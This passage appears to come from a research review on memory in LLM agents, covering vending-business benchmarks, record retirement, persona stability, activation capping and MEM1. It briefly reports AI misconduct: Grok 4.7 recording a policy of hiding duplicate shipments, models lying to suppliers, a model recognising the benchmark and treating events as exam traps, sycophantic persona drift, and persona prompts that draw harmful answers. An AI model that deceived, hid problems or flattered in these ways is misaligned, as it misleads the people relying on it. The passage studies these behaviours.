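Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents collapsed because their context windows had filled up. For the nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the window filled. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns.

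The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without it the correlation is 0.81. This doesn't prove the opposite, because with so few averages another factor, such as how much a model does each day, could easily affect both numbers. The order of events is also ambiguous. On average, Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling well before their windows were full, so dropped text is an unlikely cause. The other seven stopped between 2 and 51 days after their windows filled. Backlund and Petersson rightly take this as evidence that a growing input didn't overload the models, since the input had stopped growing by then, but the same delay would be expected if the agents had lost some older fact they needed.

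The logs are better evidence. When an agent misreads a delivery date, it has usually just received the e-mail containing that date, so a larger window would not help. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. They tested only one weak model this way, and its results were very uneven, so the test is only a warning against assuming that more history must help.

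The external stores didn't prevent the collapses either. GPT-4o mini used them about equally often whatever the size of its context window. Sonnet wrote a long summary to the scratchpad every day and never read one back, although Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing may have helped it reason. They didn't test any model without the stores, so we can't tell what the stores contributed. The person used the scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers, which rarely change.

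### A full year

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder and runs for a simulated year. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is its bank balance at the end. An outside summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, gives the context window as 69,000 tokens, with automatic trimming. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an agent near the end of the year must rely on its notes for most of what happened earlier.

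Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result.

In the original test, on average, every model eventually stopped selling, and the agents used their tools much less after about day 120. Andon Labs reports that the best newer models use their tools at a steady rate all year. They also get better prices by negotiating persistently or finding other suppliers. But the note and reminder tools changed along with the models, so these results don't show how much the models or the tools contributed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out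 more generally that it is hard to tell from final totals why agents succeed or fail.

Newer models still misremember prices "all the time", according to Andon Labs. It therefore counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window when the model made the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Misconduct can also persist through an agent's notes, as when Grok 4.7 recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

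A model can also bring beliefs from its training. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled details of the original paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. It assumed that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But it placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

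### When the facts reverse

In the vending business, it is hard to tell errors in the records from errors in reasoning about them. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) isolates the problem of outdated records in a much simpler setting. A program receives 160 tasks in a row and must choose a tool for each without knowing which one the test will accept. It can store what worked and look it up when a similar task comes along.

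The tasks come in four phases of 40. The accepted tools stay the same in the first phase and change slightly in the second. The third phase is an unannounced full reversal, in which the tools that used to work fail and others work instead. The fourth is a return phase. Zhou and colleagues ran this with 50 random seeds, then repeated it with real data files and real software tools. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded during the reversal.

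| Rule for the memory | Simulated tools | Real files and tools |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Append-only: keep every record in use | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Overwrite with the latest success | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Retire contradicted records (TEPA) | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory. More surprisingly, overwriting old entries with new ones did no better, because this version of overwriting stores only successes. Suppose the store contains the entry "spreadsheet files: use tool A", and after the reversal only tool B works. The program follows the entry and fails. It has no success to store, so it keeps the entry about tool A and follows it again next time. A program without memory has no such entry to follow, so it sometimes chooses tool B by chance.

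TEPA also learns from failures. Each record has a count of the times it worked, s, and of the times the outcome contradicted it, f. From these, the software estimates how likely the record is to be valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It retires the record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the record's recent success rate falls below 0.34 once there are at least three outcomes. The second condition matters most in a sudden reversal. A record with ten successes would need 25 failures before q fell below 0.3, because the earlier successes keep q high. Retired records go into an archive that ordinary searches don't cover, and they can come back if they prove true again. When Zhou and colleagues switched off only retirement, the score during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.211.

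They also give a simple condition for when a memory does more harm than good. Suppose the agent retrieves an outdated record with probability ξ and then follows it with probability η. If b is the benefit that it gets from records that are still valid, an append-only memory is worse than none when

ξη > b

For example, if an agent retrieves an outdated record in half of its tasks and follows it 60 percent of the time, outdated records spoil 30 percent of the tasks. The memory is worth having only if its valid records save more tasks than that.

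Retirement seems to hurt performance slightly in calmer periods. TEPA led append-only memory by 0.740 during the reversal, which made up a quarter of the tasks. That phase alone would have given it an overall lead of 0.185, but the actual lead was 0.167, so TEPA must have been about two percentage points behind on average in the other three phases.

Overwriting works well when somebody states the new fact outright. In a separate test, a language model answered questions about a long list of facts in which later entries contradicted earlier ones. Overwriting and TEPA both scored 0.890, and append-only memory scored 0.583. A shop agent is in this position when its supplier announces a new price, but if it only notices that its orders keep failing, it is in the position of the program with tool A.

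TEPA also needs information about which records concern the same thing, which the tests supplied in a fixed format. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted this information for 20 percent of the tasks, the score during the reversal fell to 0.777. On a much longer version of the fact test, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while append-only memory scored 0.350, although these extra tests had at most 100 questions each. In a test where users changed their preferences, a version of TEPA that checked new records before using them did no better overall than an agent with no memory.

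The most important limitation is that simple deterministic programs, not language models, made the choices in the reversal tests. A language model might notice two failures in a row and ignore its notes. The figures of 0.21 and 0.31 describe an agent that trusts its records, and the tests did not measure whether language models do.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

There is evidence that they often do. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store their past tasks and answers and use the most similar ones as examples. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network of devices. All three ran on GPT-4o mini in the main experiments.

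The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call *experience-following*. This correlation doesn't prove that the agent was copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a more convincing comparison, they retrieved the same examples for the driving agent but replaced its stored answers with correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so errors in its own records had been lowering its performance. When the agent stored everything it did, this performance gap grew during the run.

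A wrong record can spread when the agent uses it as an example for later tasks. Suppose a clinician asks the hospital agent how many patients had pneumonia, and the agent's code counts hospital stays instead of patients, so someone admitted three times counts three times. The harness stores the question and the code. When someone asks about patients with asthma, the agent retrieves the earlier code as an example and copies the faulty line, and the harness stores that answer too. For the next question of this kind, the agent may retrieve two examples with the same error. If each wrong record serves as an example for three later tasks and the agent copies the error half the time, each wrong record leads to an average of 1.5 new ones, and the number of errors grows.

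Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records.

| Rule for adding records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to a fixed set of examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than learning nothing new in all three cases, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. Filtering by the correct answer gave the best results, but an agent at work usually doesn't have it. Filtering by the language model's approval helped the hospital agent a great deal, but the driving agent still did worse than with its fixed examples.

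Deleting records depends on the same judgment. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had led to poor results in later tasks. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 percent when they judged results by the correct answers, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent when a language model judged them, because the judge sometimes removed useful records. Deleting records the agent seldom retrieved was safer. It cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 and barely changed its accuracy.

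### Records an agent can check

Most research has gone into building up and searching an agent's memory. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works and found much less on how to correct, recover or remove what an agent has stored. The failures above suggest four habits: date each record, name its source, retire it when evidence contradicts it, and check the world before acting on it. A note for the vending business might read:

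```
Order 12: 60 cans of Red Bull, paid 3 March.
Supplier's e-mail, 3 March: delivery expected 6 March.
Storage checked 6 March, 8:00: not there yet.
Next: check storage again before filling the machine
  or complaining to the supplier.
```

The dates would have helped both Sonnet and Haiku. A delivery expected on 6 March may not arrive that day, and a storage room that is empty at eight in the morning may no longer be empty in the afternoon.

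Age alone is a poor guide to whether a record is still true. A supplier's address may be good for years, while a stock count can be wrong within an hour. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose giving each record a weight that shrinks with time:

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here Δτ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the record, η sets how fast the weight shrinks overall, and κ sets whether most of the loss comes early or late. The software would archive a record once its weight fell below a threshold. This removes unused records, but a false record that the agent retrieves every day would keep its full weight. Measuring Δτ from the last time somebody *confirmed* the record would avoid this. Lam and colleagues also propose checking new entries for consistency before storing them and anchoring the memory to a reliable record of the facts.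 Their framework is a conceptual design, so it offers no evidence that these measures work.

If each record names its source, the agent can judge in a later call how far to trust it. The storage tool's reports are better evidence about stock than a supplier's promises, and both are better than the agent's own conclusions. Any summary of the agent's notes should keep these differences. Otherwise "the supplier expects to deliver on 6 March" can easily become "delivered 6 March".

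When a record turns out to be false, the agent also has to deal with anything it derived from that record. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in other forms. If the shop agent corrects a price in its key-value store but not in a summary, a later search may return the old price. Keeping the retired record in an archive, as TEPA does, at least makes it possible to trace which decisions relied on it.

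Checking is the only one of these habits that brings in new information about the world. It is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the record is false, L is the loss from acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of checking. Looking in the storage room costs a few minutes of simulated time, and failing to look cost Sonnet the whole business. Anthropic's coding routine follows the same reasoning when each new session starts the application and tests it before relying on the last session's notes.

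An agent can't look up every fact it has recorded. The shop agent can look up its balance and stock, but not whether a supplier agreed to a discount by phone. It has to store that record with its source, and ask the supplier again if an important decision depends on it.

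## Simulated townspeople and assistants: keeping a persona stable

A shop agent that records a supplier's promises also makes promises that its customers expect it to keep. They may also expect it to be as polite and honest next month as it is today. An agent's persona includes its commitments, manner and values. Luo and colleagues' last premise is that memory modules make this persona stable by turning past interactions into lasting traits.

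An agent can lose one part of its persona while keeping others. It may forget a promise or contradict what it said about its past. It may also remember every fact and still become more flattering from one message to the next. A written record helps with forgotten promises, but it is much less clear that it helps with flattery.

### The townspeople of Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) popularised this idea. It placed 25 agents running on GPT-3.5 in Smallville, a simulated town with a café, a pub and a college. Each agent started with a one-paragraph description of its job, character and relationships, which the software split into phrases and stored as separate memories. John Lin, a pharmacist, began with the memories that he loved helping people and thought his neighbour Sam Moore was kind. Each agent's persona was in the same store as everything it later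 saw and did.

This store, the *memory stream*, soon held too much for the context window. At each step the software scored every record in three ways:

- *Recency* is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the record.
- *Importance* is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when it creates the record. Tidying a room got 2, and asking someone on a date got 8.
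- *Relevance* is the similarity in meaning between the record and the present situation.

The software rescaled each measure so that the lowest record got 0 and the highest got 1, then added the three results. It put as many of the highest-scoring records into the input as would fit.

Suppose that Maria asks Isabella, who runs the café, about the Valentine's Day party, and that Isabella's stream holds only three records. With invented ratings, the scores are as follows (rescaled values in brackets):

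| Record | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned the party with Maria | 12 | 0.942 (0.70) | 7 (0.71) | 0.8 (1.00) | 2.41 |
| Opened the café to make people feel welcome | 40 | 0.818 (0.00) | 9 (1.00) | 0.5 (0.50) | 1.50 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 (1.00) | 2 (0.00) | 0.2 (0.00) | 1.00 |

If only two records fit in Isabella's input, it includes the ones about the party and her reason for opening the café, but not the one about the refrigerator. The older record about her character ranks above the recent, trivial one because of its importance rating.

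*Reflection* comes closest to what Luo and colleagues describe. When the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day, the model read the latest 100 records and proposed three questions about them. The software retrieved records for each question, and the model wrote conclusions that cited their evidence. One conclusion was that Klaus was dedicated to his research. These conclusions were added to the stream, where later reflections could build on them. When someone asked Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, the version without reflection chose Wolfgang, whom he met often but only in passing. The version with reflection chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

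The agents also stored plans, which the model wrote for a whole day and then divided into hours and minutes. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch three times, at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

### What the raters judged

After two game days, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, plans and likely reactions, and their views of other agents. They put the same questions to versions of the agents that lacked some or all of these components. For comparison, they paid one person per agent to watch a replay of the agent's life and answer in its voice. A hundred raters ranked the answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for games.

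| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Paid human writers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All differences were statistically significant except the one between the human writers and the agents without memory. If Park and colleagues used TrueSkill's default settings, as an average score of about 25 suggests, raters would prefer the full system to the one without memory in about 93 of 100 comparisons, and to the one without reflection in about 69 of 100.

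Some errors remained even in the full system. Rajiv had heard that Sam was running in the local election but said he hadn't been following it. Tom knew what he intended to discuss at Isabella's party but wasn't sure there was one. Agents seldom invented whole events, but they embellished real ones. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was a candidate but added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a book by an eighteenth-century economist with the same name.

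Believability is different from consistency, because an agent can give two believable answers that contradict each other. For each question, the raters compared answers from the five sources in the table, so nobody compared one agent's answers to the same question on different days.

Isabella's persona did change. Other agents suggested ideas for her party that did not match her interests, such as a Shakespeare reading. She rarely said no, and in a later interview she claimed to be very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to be cooperative was partly responsible. The memory stream probably contributed too, because it stored those conversations and could return them when someone asked about her interests. Memory may well have turned the other agents' suggestions into a lasting trait.

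### Measuring whether an agent stays the same

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose five measures of a stable identity, each between 0 and 1:

- *Identifiability* is the share of fresh copies of an agent that describe themselves as their instructions do.
- *Continuity* is the share of questions about earlier steps in a session that the agent answers correctly.
- *Consistency* is the share of pairs of answers that agree when someone asks the same thing in different words.
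- *Persistence* is the similarity of the agent's descriptions of itself and its goals from one session to the next.
- *Recovery* is how far the agent returns to its original state when someone corrects it after a disturbance.

The persistence formula shows how hard it is to put a number on identity. If Fₜ is the agent's self-description in session t, and d is the distance in meaning between two descriptions, then over D sessions

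P = 1/(D − 1) × Σ max(0, 1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / (d_max + ε))

where d_max is the largest distance between any two sessions and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that an agent drifts steadily in one direction over eleven sessions. Each step covers a tenth of the total distance, so P is 0.9, however far the agent ends up from where it started. If another agent merely alternates between two wordings of the same description, every step equals the largest distance and P is about 0. A better measure would compare each session with the original persona and use a fixed scale.

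Perrier and Bennett tried their measures on small simulations with GPT-4o mini, and nearly all the scores were exactly 0 or 1. Identifiability was 0 in all five of the main identity tests because the agents didn't reliably state their assigned name and role. In a test across sessions, persistence was perfect with or without a retrieval memory. But the agent planned worse with the memory, so a perfect identity score did not mean the memory was helping.

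An older study, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), measured personality directly. Pairs of agents discussed 36 personal questions, such as what they regretted never having told someone. After every 12 questions, the model filled in 14 psychological questionnaires with the conversation so far in its input. The researchers counted how many of 40 scales showed no statistically significant change.

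LLaMA 3.1 8B stayed stable on 23 scales, compared with 6 for the 70B model and 7 for the 405B model. In the two other families with several sizes, the larger model was also less stable. Choi and colleagues suggest that larger models invented human life stories, which then became part of the input and influenced later answers. Smaller models tended to speak as an AI explaining the topic, so some of their stability came from not really taking part.

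Assigning a persona helped LLaMA 3.1 405B much more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o kept 5 scales steady without a persona, 2 with an outgoing, goal-oriented one and 6 with a sensitive, empathetic one. LLaMA 3.1 405B kept 7, 16 and 10 steady in the same conditions. These models are now old, but the result still matters because the agents changed even though the whole conversation was available to them.

### Giving a model its last decision back

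In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) tested a narrower question, whether a model sticks to a decision that it can read. They gave models eight dilemmas from student life with no single right answer. The model sorted the information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals, then chose an action. The software then asked for a decision again, with or without the first output in the input. The *decision flip rate* is the share of these pairs of decisions in which the two actions differ.

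When the input included the stored output, the flip rates of 19 older models ranged from 0.01 to 0.85, so some almost never reversed their decision and others usually did. Lee and Park suggest that some models treated the stored state as a new problem to solve, or as an invitation to improve their answer.

Newer models did much better. In a group of twelve, storing the first output cut the average flip rate from 0.385 to 0.069, and six models never changed their decision. This is good evidence that current models usually keep to a recorded decision.

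The result is slightly less uniform than it looks, because Lee and Park left a thirteenth model, GPT-4.1 mini, out of the main analysis. One reason was that OpenAI announced the model's retirement during the experiment. The other was that it was the only model that reversed itself more often with the stored state, and the researchers acknowledge that they used this reason after seeing the data. They report that including the model does not change the direction of any finding.

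The models in this experiment had no assigned personas, and nobody argued with their decisions. A model could also score 0 by copying the code of its earlier action. Low flip rates therefore show that a record can preserve an unchallenged commitment, but not that the commitment was a good one.

### Looking up who the agent is

An agent can lose its persona if the harness stops sending the persona instructions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an agent whose harness sent them only on the first turn. Every later turn kept the conversation history but used the harness's own bare instructions. Resending the persona instructions every turn fixes this, and requires memory only in the wide sense.

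Other designs retrieve the persona piece by piece. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) worry that new experiences dilute an agent's core traits when both are kept in a single store, as in Smallville. They put the traits in a separate graph of facts, for example that Alice, a candidate for mayor, is politically conservative. At each step, a model selects which kinds of facts to look up based on the agent's situation, and the software adds those facts to the input as plain sentences.

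They tested this in a simulated election with two candidates, Alice and Bob. *Identity recall* is the average similarity between an agent's answers and the correct answers on a 20-question quiz about itself. At the seventh and last step, with GPT-4o mini, retrieval raised identity recall from 0.51 to 0.58 for Alice and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Bob.

These are modest gains from only four runs per condition. The comparison also favoured the new system, because its agents could search the graph during the quiz. A second measure, in which GPT-4.1 rated how well each action fitted the agent's persona, avoids this problem. Alice's actions fitted better with retrieval for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but they fitted better still when the input always contained her whole graph.

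Alice's graph had only 16 links between facts, and for a persona that fits in a paragraph, resending the paragraph seems at least as good as retrieving parts of it. But the weaker model, GPT-4o mini, tended to get stuck in repetitive conversations, and its simulation took 524 minutes without the graph, 409 with the full graph and 218 with retrieval. Platnick and colleagues think the full set of facts overwhelmed the model, although 16 short facts are not much text.

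Retrieval is more useful when a character has a whole life to draw on. *HEART-Bench* (2026) asked 16 models to predict what a character would decide, given 30 memories but no description of the character's personality. All 16 did best with the character's own memories selected for that situation. The character's own memories from other situations, or even random ones, still worked better than relevant memories from someone else's life, so the memories carried information about the character as well as the situation. *MemoryForge* (2026) found that broad summaries of periods in a character's life were especially important for a consistent persona. This supports the idea behind reflection, that a few general conclusions can keep a character more consistent than many single events can.

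### Drift with every memory intact

An alternative to Luo and colleagues' premise is that an agent's persona depends mainly on the model's training and on how the model processes the current text. If so, the persona can drift even when the agent's memory is intact.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) measured how faithfully models played assigned roles in long dialogues that still fit well inside the context window. Faithfulness fell steadily as the dialogues went on, and the models' personality scores moved towards those of the same models with no assigned role. The role description was still in the input, so this state was ignored rather than dropped. A common explanation, summarised in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is attentional dilution, in which the instructions at the start of a long conversation lose influence.

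The default persona can drift too. Developers train most chat models to behave as a helpful, honest assistant. The weights store this persona, so every new conversation starts with it, without the need for a memory module. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this persona in the *activations* of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the internal values a model computes as it processes text.

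1. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role.
2. Another model checked whether each response actually played the role.
3. For each role, they averaged the activations over the successful responses. They did the same for responses in which the model behaved normally.
4. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the average of the normal responses.

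The researchers call the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. A response's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment. Adding a vector along this axis also changed behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant end and prompted it to act as a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

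They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns between each model and a simulated user. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing. They drifted far from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. This happened in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message rather than on where the model was before, although that message itself depends on the earlier conversation. The message's meaning accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the position of the next response, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. The drift was therefore not mainly a gradual wearing away of the persona. In one example, practical questions brought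 Qwen back to the assistant range after a user had made it play a criminal information broker.

A model that had first answered in a role far from the assistant on the axis was also more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself mattered too, since "angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

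### Limiting the activations

If drift happens in the activations, developers can try to stop it there. Lu and colleagues call their method *activation capping*. In some of the model's layers, the software replaces the activation vector h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

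The researchers set τ near the assistant's typical position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested 1,100 prompts designed to obtain harmful answers by giving the model a persona. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. They used these tests to choose the best setting, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

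They also replayed a few conversations in which the models had drifted without any such prompt. In one, a user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". Given the same messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion.

Capping gives a stateless model a steadier persona without adding memory, so external memory can't be the only route to stability. But the evidence comes from tests with simulated users on fairly small models that had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which most developers who rent a model through an interface don't have. And it holds the model near its default assistant persona, so an agent playing Isabella would need limits fitted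 to that character.

### Facts, manner and pressure

Memory helps most clearly when a persona consists of facts. *PICon* (2026) asked agents with assigned personas the same basic questions again in a new session, with no earlier conversation in the input. Some systems' answers matched much better than others'. Always picking the most probable token did not reliably help when the order of the questions changed. If the persona description doesn't say where a character went to school, the model may invent a different school in each session, for the same reason that it can't keep a secret number it never wrote down. Saving the first answer and including it in later inputs would prevent the contradiction. The same method works for a promise to a customer, provided that the agent records the promise and the harness includes the record when it matters.

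Stored text can also help keep an agent's style and personality consistent. *AI YOU Town* (2026) compared agents that received a periodic refresh of their stored persona with agents that had the original persona prompt and the full dialogue. Over 100 turns, the refresh improved every measure of role-play, most of all the consistency of the character's style. In a game of accusation and persuasion, it also reduced drift in personality traits for three of four models. GPT-4o mini's drift fell from 0.036 to 0.008, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose slightly, from 0.013 to 0.015. The agents without the refresh still had their persona in the input, so the refresh probably helped by repeating the persona and making it more prominent, rather than by restoring lost information.

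Yielding to pressure is a harder case, because memory can make it worse. Many assistants store a profile of the user, which can improve their answers. On a test of personalised answers, *EverMemOS* (2026) raised accuracy from 43.9 to 53.3 percent by adding a user profile to the retrieved conversations. However, the profile describes the user's character, not the assistant's. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it *memory-induced sycophancy* when a user's stored beliefs or traits sway an answer that should not depend on them. For example, a note that a customer distrusts vaccines could make an assistant less willing to give a plain answer about their safety.

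*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that user memory profiles were associated with more agreement of this kind. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it was poor at building profiles.

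## MEM1 and long context: whether the memory has to be external

User profiles, progress files and vector databases sit outside the model that reads them. An agent could instead rewrite its own short summary at every step, read its entire history each time, or carry state inside the network. Each of these three alternatives conflicts with a different part of the argument for external memory.

### One update in MEM1

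Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to work from a short running summary and discard everything else. The agent receives several questions at once and answers them by searching Wikipedia. Suppose that one question asks where the director of a certain film was born, and another asks which river flows through a certain city. A typical step runs as follows:

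1. The input contains the questions, the latest summary, the last search query and its results.
2. The model writes a new summary, which combines the old one with anything useful in the results and works out what to do next. It might note the director's name, record that the river question is still open, and decide to look up the director's birthplace.
3. The model writes a new search query, or its final answers if it is ready.
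4. The harness deletes the old summary, query and results. It then runs the new search and adds the results, with a note of how many turns are left.

Zhou and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on pairs of questions from two existing collections. The only reward was one point for each correct answer. A summary that dropped a necessary fact usually led to a wrong answer, so training favoured summaries that kept those facts.

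The deletions complicate training because reinforcement learning normally treats one attempt as a continuous text in which every token can depend on all the earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues joined the steps into one long sequence and applied an attention mask, which hides from each token any text that the harness had deleted before the model wrote that token. Without the mask, training would have calculated probabilities as though the model could still see the old search results.

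### What happened as the tasks grew

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on up to 16 questions at a time. The table gives the average number of correct answers, and the length of the longest text the model handled in the 16-question task.

| Model | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | Peak tokens, 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1, 7B | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1,040 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, same running summary, no special training | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1,330 |
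| Qwen2.5 7B, with the A-Mem retrieval memory | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 1,880 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full history | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 4,330 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, full history | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 3,840 |

MEM1's peak token count rose only from 640 to 1,040 as the number of questions went from 2 to 16. On the largest task, it answered more than three times as many questions correctly as a model twice its size, in less than a third of the time.

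Two correct answers out of 16 is still a poor result. The agent had at most 20 turns, with one search per turn, so it could make little more than one search per question. The scoring also gave zero to any reply with the wrong number of answers, which may partly explain why the 14B model got fewer answers right with 16 questions than with eight. The model can't have run out of space, since its history peaked at under 4,000 tokens on average.

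Training clearly made the running summary work, because the untrained model did badly with the same procedure. In a simulated online shop, GPT-4o's score fell from 25.5 to 13.8 when the harness deleted its history in this way, while a version of MEM1 trained for the shop scored 70.9. But Zhou and colleagues did not give a second 7B model the same training on the same pairs of questions while keeping its full history, so their results don't show that a summary is better than a full history when both models are trained the same way.

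MEM1's summary is still external memory in the broad sense. The weights don't change while the agent works, and the summary is ordinary text that the harness carries from one call to the next. Training taught the model to summarise, but the facts of each task stay in the text. MEM1 is therefore compatible with the first premise of Luo and colleagues, but it challenges the third, because an agent can keep reasoning for at least 20 turns without a separate memory module.

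### When the question comes later

MEM1's questions are always in its context, so it can use them to select what to keep. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, also tested agents without advance information about what they would have to remember. They trained Qwen3.5-9B separately with each of five methods for managing its history, using the same reinforcement learning recipe and a 32,768-token window each time.

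One version summarised its history whenever the window was nearly full and continued from the summary. Another version, GrepMem, did the same but also kept a complete plain-text log, which the agent could search for words or patterns without embeddings or an index.

On one benchmark, the agent read a stream of records up to 968,000 tokens long before it saw any of the 24 questions about them. GrepMem answered 95 to 97 percent correctly. Neither summaries alone nor a method that hid old tool results got above 21 percent. On research tasks where the agent knew all three of its questions from the start, GrepMem beat summaries alone by only 8.8 percentage points.

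The large gap is expected, because a summary of limited length can't hold thousands of arbitrary values, however well the model writes it. An agent that may have to answer a question about any of them must keep the originals somewhere. The gap is therefore strong evidence for external memory in the narrow sense, although a log with a search tool is about the simplest store possible. The benchmark also suits this kind of search, because the records contain exact names and codes. An agent trying to find out why something crashed would have to guess which words the log used.

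### The price of resending everything

Suppose that every step of a task adds 1,000 tokens of actions and results. If the harness resends the whole history, the input is 1,000 tokens long at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 1,000 × n at step n. The total over n steps is

1,000 × n(n + 1)/2

so a task twice as long costs about four times as much. If the harness sends a 1,000-token summary and the 1,000 newest tokens instead, the total is 2,000 × n, and a task twice as long costs twice as much.

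Two details of real pricing narrow the gap. Providers can reuse stored computations for the part of an input that hasn't changed, and *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic charge a tenth of the normal price for those tokens. A summary that changes at every step doesn't get this discount. The model also has to write the summary, and output usually costs more than input. The table gives all costs in full-price input tokens, assuming that an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

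| Steps | History, no discount | History, with discount | Summary, input only | Summary, including writing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,275,000 | 172,500 | 100,000 | 350,000 |
| 100 | 5,050,000 | 595,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| 200 | 20,100,000 | 2,190,000 | 400,000 | 1,400,000 |

Under these assumptions, resending the history is cheaper up to step 121, and the summary is cheaper after that. A summary that replaces some of the model's ordinary reasoning, as MEM1's does, would become cheaper sooner. The discount cuts the cost of rereading the history to a tenth, but the total cost still grows with the square of the number of steps.

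### Recalling a conversation

An agent with a long context window may not need a summary or an external store for most tasks. On this view, the model is still stateless but doesn't have to lose track of the task, because the harness drops nothing from the prompt. InfiAgent compared its files only with compressed prompts, but other studies have given the model its full history.

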